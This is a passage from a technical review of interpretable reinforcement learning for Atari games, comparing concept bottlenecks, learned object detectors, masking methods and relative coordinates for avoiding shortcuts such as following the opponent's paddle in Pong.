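The bound is very loose. In the ring, it allows a loss of up to 380 for the second concept, although the total reward can never exceed 10 and the largest actual loss is 0.9. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is uninformative once it exceeds the largest possible total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, that happens when $\epsilon$ reaches 0.005, while Q-values can be as high as 100. In a game like Pong, $\epsilon$ is very unlikely to be below 0.005, so the bound gives a reason to prefer a small abstraction error but doesn't guarantee that the agent will play well.

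#### The optimisation problem

Let $x_j = 1$ if DRS selects concept $c_j$, and let $Y_{s,s'} = 1$ if it counts states $s$ and $s'$ as separated. DRS solves

$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}),$$

where it can select at most $k$ concepts, and a pair can count as separated only if at least one selected concept gives different answers for the two states. The full problem has two more constraints:

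- **Order:** a pair can count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
- **Actions:** at least a share $\rho$ of the pairs with different best actions must count as separated.

Raman and colleagues prove that with the order constraint and $\rho = 0$, the solution has the smallest abstraction error that $k$ concepts allow. In their experiments, however, they set $\rho$ to 0.75 and drop the order constraint because it is too strict. Restoring it made agents worse at CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Without the constraint, DRS minimises a sum over all pairs of states instead of the worst case, so the proof no longer applies.

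A trained policy plays 200,000 steps to generate the states, and a separate network estimates the Q-values. In Pong, those steps produced only 1,951 distinct combinations of answers to the bank's 228 concepts, so DRS could select concepts in under ten minutes.

### Two concepts that almost always agree

Would DRS reject the Pong shortcut? Raman and colleagues didn't test this, but an invented example suggests that it might not. Suppose DRS can select only one of two concepts, "the ball is above me" and "the opponent is above me", and that the two agree in 99% of 1,000 sampled states:

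| Ball above | Opponent above | States |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 495 |
| No | No | 495 |
| Yes | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 5 |

Suppose also that the right move depends only on the ball, so the Q-distance is 1 between states with the ball on different sides and 0 otherwise. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs with the ball on different sides. The ball concept separates all of them, so its loss is 0. The opponent concept misses 495 × 5 + 5 × 495 = 4,950 of them, or 2%, and easily satisfies the 75% rule for actions.

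With perfect Q-values, DRS would select the ball, but only because of ten states in a thousand. The network that estimates the Q-values learns from the same kind of play, so it could pick up the shortcut too. If its estimates followed the opponent in those ten states, DRS would select the opponent instead. Raman and colleagues prove that small errors in the Q-values do limited harm, but their proof depends on the largest error in any state, which here would be as large as the differences DRS measures.

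The margin also depends on how DRS counts. If it counts each row of the table once, regardless of how many states the row contains, the opponent concept misses half of the four important pairs. A larger bank would split the common rows into many more combinations than the rare ones, so this share would probably fall again.

The order constraint would make the difference much clearer. Suppose the Q-distances of the 250,000 pairs vary slightly, and the 4,950 pairs that the opponent concept misses are spread evenly among them. The first miss would come about 50 places from the top of the ranking, and no pair with a smaller Q-distance could count as separated. The opponent concept would then do nearly as badly as having no concept. This protection still requires accurate Q-values and at least a few states in which the concepts disagree.

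Even a correct ranking might not remove the shortcut. In the Pong experiments, DRS selected 57 concepts, a quarter of the bank. The bank included the opponent's height, its vertical speed and its position relative to the ball. Once DRS has selected the useful ball concepts, adding the opponent concepts brings little benefit, but the problem includes no penalty for adding them. An agent that receives both the ball and opponent concepts can learn the shortcut, as the unguided SCoBots did.

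Suau and colleagues formalize the underlying problem. They call a set of variables π-Markov if it is enough to predict rewards and what happens next in the states that policy π visits. Such a set can leave out a variable that matters in other states. For example, the empty set is enough for a policy that always stays put. Choosing concepts from one policy's games therefore risks keeping only those needed for predictions in the states that policy visits.

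### Results on Pong, Boxing and MiniGrid

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with random selection and two simpler rules. One rule picks the concepts whose answers vary most, and the other picks those that best account for differences in Q-values. With exact concept values, policies using DRS scored 28% higher than the best alternative in MiniGrid (a small maze with a key and a door) and 5% higher in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. When a neural network predicted the concepts from images, DRS matched or beat the alternatives in all three environments.

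The poor Pong result doesn't support the argument above. An agent that relies on the opponent still scores well in ordinary Pong and would score badly on LazyEnemy, which the researchers didn't try. They also list the selected concepts only for MiniGrid, so we don't know whether DRS selected the opponent in Pong.

In MiniGrid, DRS selected on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the two simpler rules left out. An agent needs to know its direction to decide whether to turn or go forward, so this result shows that DRS can find useful concepts. It does not show that DRS can reject misleading ones, because no concept in MiniGrid is known to be a misleading stand-in for another.

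### Changing the game to separate the concepts

The two concepts would be much easier to separate if the sample included games in which they often disagree. If they disagreed in half the states, as they might in a modified Pong, the opponent concept would miss 125,000 of the 250,000 important pairs instead of 4,950. But someone would have to suspect the opponent concept to choose that modification, and the Q-values would have to be accurate in the modified game too.

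In Freeway, Dillies and colleagues found that their equation-finding tool had included byte 22 of the console's memory in its rule for how the cars move. That byte is −1 throughout play, so the tool had used it in place of a constant. Because the byte never varies, ordinary play could not show whether it affected the cars. When the researchers intervened and changed it, the cars' speed stayed the same, which ruled it out as a cause.

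Related methods exist for agents that learn by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) showed that such agents can pick up features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. Its remedy, as described in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), is to split the input into separate factors, train a policy that can work with any subset of them, and then act in the environment to find the right subset. The number of subsets doubles with each added factor, and the 2019 paper tested the remedy only in simplified settings.

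In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead change each run's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. That guarantee would help prevent losses like the one in Boxing, where pruning probably removed something the agent needed. However, the method isn't guaranteed to find every misleading feature, and the researchers tested it only on CartPole and a simulated reaching arm.

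## Do concept bottlenecks still work when the concepts must be read from pixels?

The SCoBots described so far did not have to find the ball on the screen, because OCAtari read its position from the console's memory. This made their comparison with pixel-based agents uneven. A network that has to extract the concepts from pixels can make mistakes, and it can also reintroduce the spurious features that the bottleneck should keep out.

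### How OCAtari finds the objects

One of OCAtari's two methods, the vision method, filters each frame by colour and applies rules about where each object can be. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. The vision method misses any object the game doesn't draw in that frame, and it would miss an object in a new colour.

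The memory method, which the SCoBots used, is about 50 times faster. To work out what the console's 128 bytes mean, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had people, random agents and DQN agents play while the vision method tracked the objects. They then looked for correlations between the bytes and the objects' properties, and also changed individual bytes to see what happened on the screen.

The memory method keeps an object on its list even when the object flickers or something covers it. The concept-based Pong agents therefore probably received the ball's position in every frame, so flicker is unlikely to explain why they followed the opponent's paddle.

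Networks that learn to find objects in Atari frames did much worse than the memory method. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. A detection counts as correct if it is within 5 pixels of the object's centre. Over seven games, the memory method averaged 94%, compared with 77% for the network SPOC and 31% for SPACE. Those figures date from 2023, but Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, still describe extracting objects from Atari games as "a fundamental challenge".

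### Adding artificial errors

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues tested whether SCoBots could learn from imperfect detections. They gave each object a 5% chance of going missing and added a random error to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained this way scored about as well as those trained without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. The test used the neural networks, not the decision trees.

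The errors were large enough that 18–25% of the shifted positions would count as wrong by the 5-pixel standard, depending on how one measures distance. That gives an F1 score of 73–80%, close to SPOC's average. Velocities are affected more, because each combines the errors of two positions. If those errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ pixels, while the ball in the earlier invented frame moved only 5 pixels per step.

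But random errors are easier to cope with than systematic ones. If the ball has an independent 5% chance of going missing in each frame, it will be missing from any given three consecutive frames only about once in 8,000 times. A real detector might miss the ball every time it passes a similar-looking object, and averaging over frames would not correct that.

### Agents trained on learned detectors

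Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBots that start from pixels:

1. A SPACE network learns to redraw each frame as a background plus separate objects. Extra training goals use motion to improve the objects' locations and keep each object's description similar from one frame to the next.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the descriptions into types, such as ball or paddle.
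3. A tracker matches objects between frames, so that the agent can calculate speeds.
4. PPO trains a neural policy on the usual relations, and an algorithm called ECLAIRE converts it into if–then rules.

The detector learns without labels, but the researchers restricted it to areas where the moving objects can appear. This excluded the scores and Boxing's timer, so a person had already decided that those displays didn't matter.

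The table shows average scores for policies with two hidden layers. Pixel-based agents scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing.

| Objects from | Policy | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCAtari | Neural network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| OCAtari | Rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
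| Learned detector | Rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

Each figure averages only five games, so the small differences in Pong mean little. The neural agents did nearly as well in that game with the learned detector as with OCAtari. In Boxing, their scores were about 30% lower with the learned detector when they used all concepts and about 50% lower when they used the pruned list.

This is surprising because the detector had a higher F1 score in Boxing than in Pong, where it often missed the ball. Detection accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will play. One possible reason is that the F1 score didn't count the tracker's mistakes. Another is that boxers change shape when they punch, which could shift the centre of the detected object and make distances unreliable.

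The detector did worst in Skiing, where it misclassified many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues didn't train a Skiing agent, because the game's delayed reward makes it hard to learn anyway.

The rules were also hard to read because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and rules that recommended different actions could apply to the same frame. The best rule-based Pong agent played well from pixels, but it had lost some of the readability that the bottleneck was meant to provide.

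### Coordinates from general-purpose vision models

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, a method that gets its object labels from existing vision models instead of people. Trained agents first play about 10,000 frames of a game. One vision model, FastSAM, outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and another, DeAot, tracks them in the frames between. A small network then learns to predict the objects' coordinates from the frames.

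Two policies share this network. One uses the network's internal features and learns from reward with PPO. The other receives only the predicted coordinates and learns to imitate the first, using short equations that a person can read. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + L_{\text{imitation}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{length}} + 2\,L_{\text{objects}},$$

where $L_{\text{length}}$ penalises long equations and $L_{\text{objects}}$ penalises wrong predictions about the objects. The coordinate network therefore keeps changing while the agent learns to play.

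INSIGHT scored higher than a neural agent with the same architecture in seven of nine Atari games and slightly lower in the other two, BeamRider and Q*bert. In Pong, it averaged 20.9 and the neural agent averaged 20.4. Freezing the coordinate network before policy training lowered INSIGHT's scores and increased the error in the coordinates that the policy used. In Pong, the average error rose from 1.3% of the screen to 3.1%.

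The Freeway result is less reassuring. INSIGHT scored 32.7 on average, about the same as the best agents, although the coordinates its policy used were off by an average of 14.8% of the screen. An agent could hardly time its crossings if it treated such inaccurate coordinates as true positions. The vision models may have confused similar cars when they made the labels, or training may have turned some coordinates into signals for something else.

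The Pong shortcut also seems to have survived. In the example that Luo and colleagues analyse, the chosen move was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, and the ball's coefficients in the equations were small. They suggest the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed behaviour. Sensitivity at one moment doesn't prove that the agent relies on the paddle, but it is consistent with an agent that follows it.

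### Asking for labels only where they help

Other bottlenecks need someone to label the concepts. Earlier methods assumed a label for every frame the agent saw in training, which can mean millions. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this to a few hundred or a few thousand by repeating four steps:

1. The current agent plays, and the program keeps a random selection of frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
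2. Several concept networks predict the concepts in each frame, and the program requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most.
3. The main concept network trains on all the labels so far.
4. That network stays fixed while PPO trains the part that chooses actions.

For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is one minus the share of networks that chose the most common answer, so it is 0.4 if three of five networks agree. For a continuous concept, disagreement is the variance of the predictions. Repeating the steps matters because an agent early in training may never reach the situations that a better agent does.

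| Task | Labels used by LICORICE | Labels with one for every frame |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (maze) | 300 | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles (maze) | 300 | 1 million |
| PixelCartPole (pole balancing) | 500 | 4 million |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million |

In all five tasks, LICORICE scored almost as well as an agent that received the true concepts. However, its labels were nearly perfect because they came from the games' code or memory rather than from people. In Pong, the agent reached 99% of the best score before its concept error fell below 25%, so a high score doesn't show that the concepts are accurate. Many of the mistakes may have been small, though, because the error measure counts any answer but the exact one as wrong.

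Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, to provide the labels. With these labels, agents reached 83% of the best score in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. GPT-4o's labels were wrong 82% of the time in Boxing and 87% in Pong. Newer models may do better, although some of Pong's concepts describe motion and can't be read from a single frame.

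### Extra information inside a concept

A bottleneck unit that predicts its concept accurately can also encode other information, a problem called concept leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to the training objective, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In principle, one unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

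Suppose a unit represents "the ball is above me", with positive values meaning yes. When the ball is above, the unit outputs 3.4 if the opponent is also above and 2.6 if the opponent is below. Both values correctly mean yes. But a policy can infer the opponent's position by checking whether the value exceeds 3, even if someone has removed every concept that mentions the opponent.

The proposed remedy requires that once the concept $C_j$ is known, its unit $Z_j$ reveals nothing more about the picture $X$. In terms of mutual information, this means $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)=0$. For a yes-or-no concept, training gives the unit a fixed target $t_j$ of 3 for yes and −3 for no, and adds the penalty

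$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j \big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the unit's average output and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Training also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the example, the noise alone would reduce the policy's accuracy in guessing the opponent's position from 100% to about 66%. The penalty pushes both outputs towards 3, where they no longer differ.

Almudévar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with deliberately incomplete lists of concepts. They measured how much of the uncertainty about an omitted feature the units removed, beyond what the concepts themselves revealed. On MPI3D, which contains pictures of simple objects, the figure was 28.1% for an ordinary concept bottleneck and zero with a strong penalty. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, the penalty lowered it only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so it is far from a complete fix on more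 varied images.

Removing leaked information can also show how much a model depended on it. Accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts were not enough for the task. In a game, a similar drop would mean that the designer had left out something the agent needs.

Leakage is a particular risk for designs with learned, continuous units. In *Escaping Local Views*, a method for teams of agents, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) represent each concept as a list of numbers and train those numbers to reconstruct the agent's observation. This is meant to connect the concepts clearly to what the agent sees, but it also trains the numbers to encode everything else in view. In *GRAIL*, a language model supplies a general definition of a relation such as "left of", and training for reward adapts it to the game. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that the relation can become meaningless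 if its link to the original definition is too weak.

SCoBots that use OCAtari avoid this problem because training can't alter their coordinates. Grandien and colleagues' agents and LICORICE are partly protected, because reward doesn't change their concept networks while the policy learns. INSIGHT is more exposed. Its units are labeled as coordinates, but the network that produces them keeps learning along with the policy.

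### When the detector takes the shortcut

A detector can also use a spurious feature to infer a concept. The policy might then respond only to the detector's estimate of the ball's position, while the detector bases that estimate partly on the opponent's paddle. Pruning the list of concepts can't remove this shortcut, because it is in the detector.

For example, a detector might estimate the ball's height by averaging the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. By the earlier estimate, the paddle is typically about 4 pixels from where one would expect the ball, so in ordinary play the average would be off by about 2 pixels and would pass a 5-pixel accuracy test about 99% of the time. In LazyEnemy, the ball might be at height 130 and the frozen opponent at 60, so the detector would output 95. A policy that correctly followed this estimate would miss the ball by 35 pixels.

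LICORICE's Pong agent may be vulnerable to this problem. Its concepts, taken from the VIPER experiment, describe only the ball and the player's own paddle, but its concept network receives the whole image. Choosing frames on which the networks disagree could help if some networks track the ball and others track the opponent, but not if they have all learned the same shortcut.

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that concept networks use the wrong parts of an image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that saliency maps for a bird's wing covered the whole bird, and that maps for leg colour didn't highlight the leg. The paper warns that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so these maps are only weak evidence.

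Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the networks more directly by changing parts of the input that shouldn't affect a concept. They used three kinds of change:

- altering everything outside the concept's region in whatever way changes the prediction most
- swapping in another real example with the same value for that concept
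- covering the region that belongs to a different concept

They found that many concept networks failed to ignore irrelevant parts of the input, even in datasets with no shortcut to learn. The first test is very severe because it can produce pictures that no one would ever encounter. The other two are closer to changes that might occur in a game.

The earlier experiment with birds on swapped backgrounds is counterevidence, because the bottlenecks there relied less on the background than a standard network did. But Koh and colleagues expect this advantage when the spurious feature is more closely correlated with the final answer than with the concepts. Pong doesn't seem to meet that condition, because the opponent's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's height, which is itself a concept. A bottleneck therefore does little to keep the detector from relying on the opponent.

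The detector's design may matter too. SPACE describes objects separately, so its estimate of the ball's position should depend mainly on the area around the ball. INSIGHT computes all its coordinates from one description of the whole frame, which makes it easier for one object to affect the estimate of another's position. Researchers could check this by freezing the opponent and comparing the predicted ball position with the position stored in memory, but none of these studies reports this test.

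### Errors at the moment of contact

Separate object representations can still interfere with one another. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) presents DLPWM, a system that learns without labels to describe a scene as a set of objects, each with its own position, size and appearance. It also learns to predict how the scene will change, and a policy learns from those predictions to control a simulated robot arm.

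DLPWM generally reconstructed scenes better than DreamerV3, a leading system that doesn't divide the scene into objects, including scenes with new combinations of shape and colour. It predicted future frames about as well as DreamerV3. But when the task was to lift a cube, policies trained on DLPWM's object descriptions did worse than DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

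Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object. The object's description began to change in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but hadn't yet moved anything. The object's description had therefore picked up information about the arm, when the policy most needed an accurate position.

They suggest this interference made the policy unstable, but they haven't shown that it caused the failures. Each experiment also used only two training runs. Giving the policy the true object positions around the moment of contact would test the explanation. They propose smoothing each description over time while also giving the policy the unsmoothed values, so it can still react quickly.

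The same weakness would harm performance in Pong, where the ball's position matters most just before it reaches the paddle. The artificial noise in the SCoBots test was equally likely at every moment, so the test couldn't measure how agents perform with a detector that fails mainly when two objects meet.

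## Are explicit concepts needed, or do simpler representations do as well?

A concept bottleneck takes a lot of human work, because someone has to choose the relations, read the decision tree and decide what to prune. If the aim is only to stop an agent from depending on the background, it might be enough to find the objects and black out everything else. Blüml and colleagues, who ran some of the LazyEnemy tests described earlier, do this with a method called OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). An ordinary convolutional network then learns from the masked image, without named relations or a decision tree.

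The general idea predates OCCAM. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added simple object representations to a standard agent, reasoning that people rely on objects and such agents had no equivalent. OCCAM goes further by removing the rest of the image.

### Four kinds of mask

OCCAM uses OCAtari to find a box around each object, then draws one of four pictures:

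- An **object mask** keeps the original pixels inside each box and blacks out the rest.
- A **binary mask** fills every box with white, which also removes colour and texture.
- A **class mask** fills each box with a shade that depends on the type of object, so a ball and a paddle look different.
- **Planes** give each type of object its own black-and-white picture. With three types and four frames, the network receives 12 pictures instead of four.

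Planes took 6–10 hours to train, compared with 2–4 hours for the other masks.

All four keep each object in its place on the screen. Blüml, Dillies and colleagues report that removing this spatial information lowers performance. In Breakout, for example, agents with masks scored between 271 and 380, while agents given a list of object coordinates scored 49.

### Pong with a lazy opponent

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with each kind of input. They then tested the agents, with and without sticky actions, on LazyEnemy, where the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent.

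| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | LazyEnemy with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | −7 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 17 |
| List of coordinates | 21 | −21 | −19 |

These results weaken the case for symbolic concepts. The masked agents had no named quantities, yet they lost much less than the pixel-based agents. The list of coordinates is the closest of the six inputs to a concept bottleneck, and the agents that used it lost every point.

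It isn't obvious why the masks helped, since they leave the opponent's paddle in the picture. They may make the ball easier to see, because a mask drawn from the console's memory would show the ball even when it flickers. This can't be the whole explanation, because a list read from memory has the same advantage.

The type of network could matter too. A convolutional network detects patterns in small areas of the picture. Just before contact, the ball and the agent's paddle are in the same small area, while the opponent's paddle is on the other side of the screen. In a list, the agent's height is as easy to compare with the opponent's as with the ball's. Training the same convolutional network on masks with and without a flickering ball would help separate these explanations.

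The ranking of the four masks is unreliable. Object masks did best without sticky actions, and planes did best with them. Each score comes from only three training runs, and without sticky actions the 95% interval for binary masks ran from −2 to 20. A pixel-based C51 agent scored 18 on LazyEnemy without sticky actions but 1 with them, so even an agent without masks can look nearly unaffected by the modified game under one set of conditions.

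### Why the list's failure doesn't settle the question

The coordinate list that failed had not been pruned. It included the opponent, and the agent learned to use that information when trained for reward, as the unguided SCoBots did. The guided SCoBots, whose list left the opponent out, still played well. A fair comparison would test masks against a pruned list, which the table doesn't include.

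Masks also weaken the shortcut without revealing it. An agent that scores 12 on LazyEnemy may well still use the opponent's paddle some of the time, but a person can't tell from the mask or the network's weights. LazyEnemy can expose the problem, but its designers already suspected the opponent's paddle from reading a policy. If nobody has found a game's shortcut yet, a masked agent is little help in deciding what to test.

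### When the mask hides something important

Masking everything but the objects can remove information the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and shoots enemies, but the masks hide the banks, which the jet has to avoid. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on a version with new colours and on one called Linear River, in which the river keeps the same width and never splits.

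| Input | Original game | New colours | Linear River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7,849 | 393 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 7,939 | 7,674 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 8,077 | 8,179 | 2,705 |
| Class masks | 8,160 | 8,164 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 7,954 | 7,995 | 2,932 |
| List of coordinates | 3,934 | 3,583 | 3,063 |

The new colours ruined the pixel-based agents' performance and barely affected that of the others. On Linear River, the masked agents scored less than half as much as the pixel-based ones.

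Blüml and colleagues argue that agents can learn the river's shape by playing, so they do worse when it changes. The scores fit this explanation well. The masked agents matched the pixel-based agents on the original game without seeing the banks, so they must have steered by something else. The river follows the same course in every game, and the enemies on it show how far the jet has travelled.

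Linear River also doesn't seem harder, since a pixel-based DQN agent's score rose from 8,987 to 13,066 on it. All five inputs that lack the banks produced similar scores, between 2,705 and 3,063, even though they describe the objects in very different ways. Drawing the banks into the masks and repeating the test would confirm the explanation.

If this explanation is right, masking created a shortcut here, because the banks determine where it is safe to fly and without them the agents relied on a memorised route. Hüyük and colleagues would call this recognition regret, since the agent's input no longer contains the information that the changed game requires.

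Ms. Pac-Man looks like a similar case, but its results are harder to interpret. The masks hide the maze walls, yet agents with object masks scored 5,880 on the original maze, compared with 3,174 for pixel-based agents. On three other mazes, no type of input led to a score above 700. The pixel-based agents failed even though they could see the new walls, so these results can't show how much hiding the walls hurts performance.

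Sorting objects by type can hurt performance when an object's type changes. When a variant of Amidar turned the enemies into pigs, the scores of agents with planes fell from 526 to 108, while those of agents with binary masks stayed at about 525. One likely reason is that the pigs appeared on a plane that had been empty throughout training, so the network had never learned to avoid anything on it.

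A compromise is to keep the original picture and add the planes. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) found that this combination was more robust than pixels alone and needed less training experience. Keeping the picture should let an agent see the riverbanks again, but it also brings back the scenery the masks were meant to remove.

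### SCoBots and masked agents on HackAtari

Delfosse and colleagues included object-centric agents in their 2025 tests on HackAtari. The table shows some of the results. The masked agents trained on 40 million frames and the pixel-based agents on 200 million.

| Game and change | Pixels | Binary masks | Planes | List of coordinates | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
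| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Pong: LazyEnemy | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice floes rearranged | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
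| Seaquest: enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 732 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

Recolouring barely affected the object-centric agents in the table, but this was an easy test for them. An agent that reads object positions from the console's memory gets the same positions whatever colour the objects are. An agent with a learned detector would do as well only if the detector still recognised the recoloured objects.

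SCoBots had the smallest overall fall in score. The paper gives it as 20%, but this appears to mean 0.2 on a scale where the human reference is 1, rather than a fifth of the SCoBots' own score. On the same scale, PPO fell by 1.2 and IMPALA by 0.5. This comparison favours agents that start with low scores, as the SCoBots often did. They scored 21 in Breakout, where agents with planes scored 371. In Kangaroo they scored zero on the original game, so their score couldn't fall on the modified version.

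The changes within each game are better evidence. Measured against their original scores, SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variants in the human study. These included LazyEnemy and the stopped cars in Freeway, where the scores of agents given a plain list of coordinates collapsed. Unguided SCoBots had failed in Pong when the opponent was invisible, so the SCoBots that scored 17 on LazyEnemy probably had the opponent pruned from their list.

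Changes to layout and rules still caused every kind of agent in the table to lose most of its score in Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. A clean list of objects doesn't help an agent that has learned only one way to use them. In Seaquest, removing the enemies also removed the agents' main source of reward, and no choice of input can fix that.

### Coordinates relative to the player

A third approach keeps the list of objects but changes how it gives their positions. Derstroff and colleagues proposed measuring every position and velocity from one chosen object, the anchor, which is usually the player's character. If object $i$ has position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$, and the anchor has position $p^\psi$ and velocity $v^\psi$, the agent receives

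$$\tilde p^{\,i} = p^i - p^\psi, \qquad \tilde v^{\,i} = v^i - v^\psi.$$

(For an anchor that can turn, the full formula also rotates the result to match the anchor's heading.)

In the invented Pong frame from earlier, the ball was at (100, 120), the player's paddle at (140, 90) and the opponent's at (16, 116). With the player's paddle as the anchor, the ball is at (−40, 30) and the opponent at (−124, 26). If the whole picture moves by some amount $b$, these numbers stay the same, because

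$$(p^i + b) - (p^\psi + b) = p^i - p^\psi.$$

The agent therefore has to learn only once what to do when the ball is 30 pixels below it. With absolute coordinates, it has to learn this again for each part of the screen.

The list also stays short, since twenty objects form 190 pairs but only 19 include the player. The agent can still work out any other distance by subtracting one relative position from another.

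Derstroff and colleagues built an agent called ORBiT, which feeds these coordinates to a transformer, a network that can compare any object on the list with any other. They trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games. The first results column gives the human-normalised score on the original games, and the others give the loss on changed versions of those games.

| Input | Network | Original games | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss on ten HackAtari variants |
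|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 69 | 88% | 7% |
| Absolute coordinates | Plain | 62 | 44% | 62% |
| Absolute coordinates | Transformer | 54 | 50% | 30% |
| Relative coordinates | Plain | 77 | 5% | 7% |
| Relative coordinates | Transformer (ORBiT) | 110 | 1% | 4% |

The losses on shifted pictures are near zero because the subtraction above gives the agent exactly the same numbers as before, so the small differences are chance. The HackAtari column is more informative, since relative coordinates made a large difference to both networks there. For example, when all the cars in Freeway were stopped, the plain network's score fell from 31 to 0 with absolute coordinates but stayed at 32 with relative ones.

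ORBiT's advantage over pixels is less clear. Its loss of 4% is close to the pixel-based agent's 7%, and most of those ten variants were mild. It still lost about 91% of its score in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. On the original games, ORBiT scored higher on average than the pixel-based agent in only 4 of the 13 (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis) and lower in 8. Its much better overall score comes from very large gains in those four games.

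The choice of network also matters, because a plain network learns to treat, say, the third entry on the list as the ball. It can therefore fail when the order changes, even if every number on the list is correct. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the plain networks lost 85–93% of their score, while the transformers lost almost nothing.

#### Do relative coordinates remove the Pong shortcut?

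Relative coordinates might encourage the shortcut because they directly give the agent the distance between the two paddles, which the unguided SCoBot used to choose its move. In the example above, this distance is the opponent's relative height of 26.

Two of the agents didn't seem to depend on having the opponent in the list. When Derstroff and colleagues removed it, the plain network with relative coordinates still scored 18, and ORBiT's score went from 13 to 14. The agents with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −20 (transformer) and −19 (plain network).

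There is no obvious reason for this. Relative coordinates make both the opponent's height and the ball's height easier to use, and the unguided SCoBots had access to both distances and still learned the shortcut. The missing opponent could also have disrupted the agents with absolute coordinates, even if they weren't using it to find the ball. LazyEnemy would be a better test because it leaves the opponent on the list and makes it misleading, but Derstroff and colleagues didn't include it.

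ORBiT's low score in ordinary Pong suggests that relative coordinates can hurt performance, since the same transformer averaged 18 with absolute coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, which makes sense because the ball bounces off fixed walls. An agent can recover absolute positions only if the list includes a fixed object.

#### Choosing the anchor

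To test how much the anchor matters, Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag, in which the agent must catch a moving target among five distractors. They trained ORBiT with four anchors and counted catches in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

Positions measured from a landmark don't change when the whole scene shifts, so the landmark agent had the same protection as the others, but it still caught almost nothing. The benefit of relative coordinates must therefore come mainly from describing the scene in terms of an object that matters to the decision.

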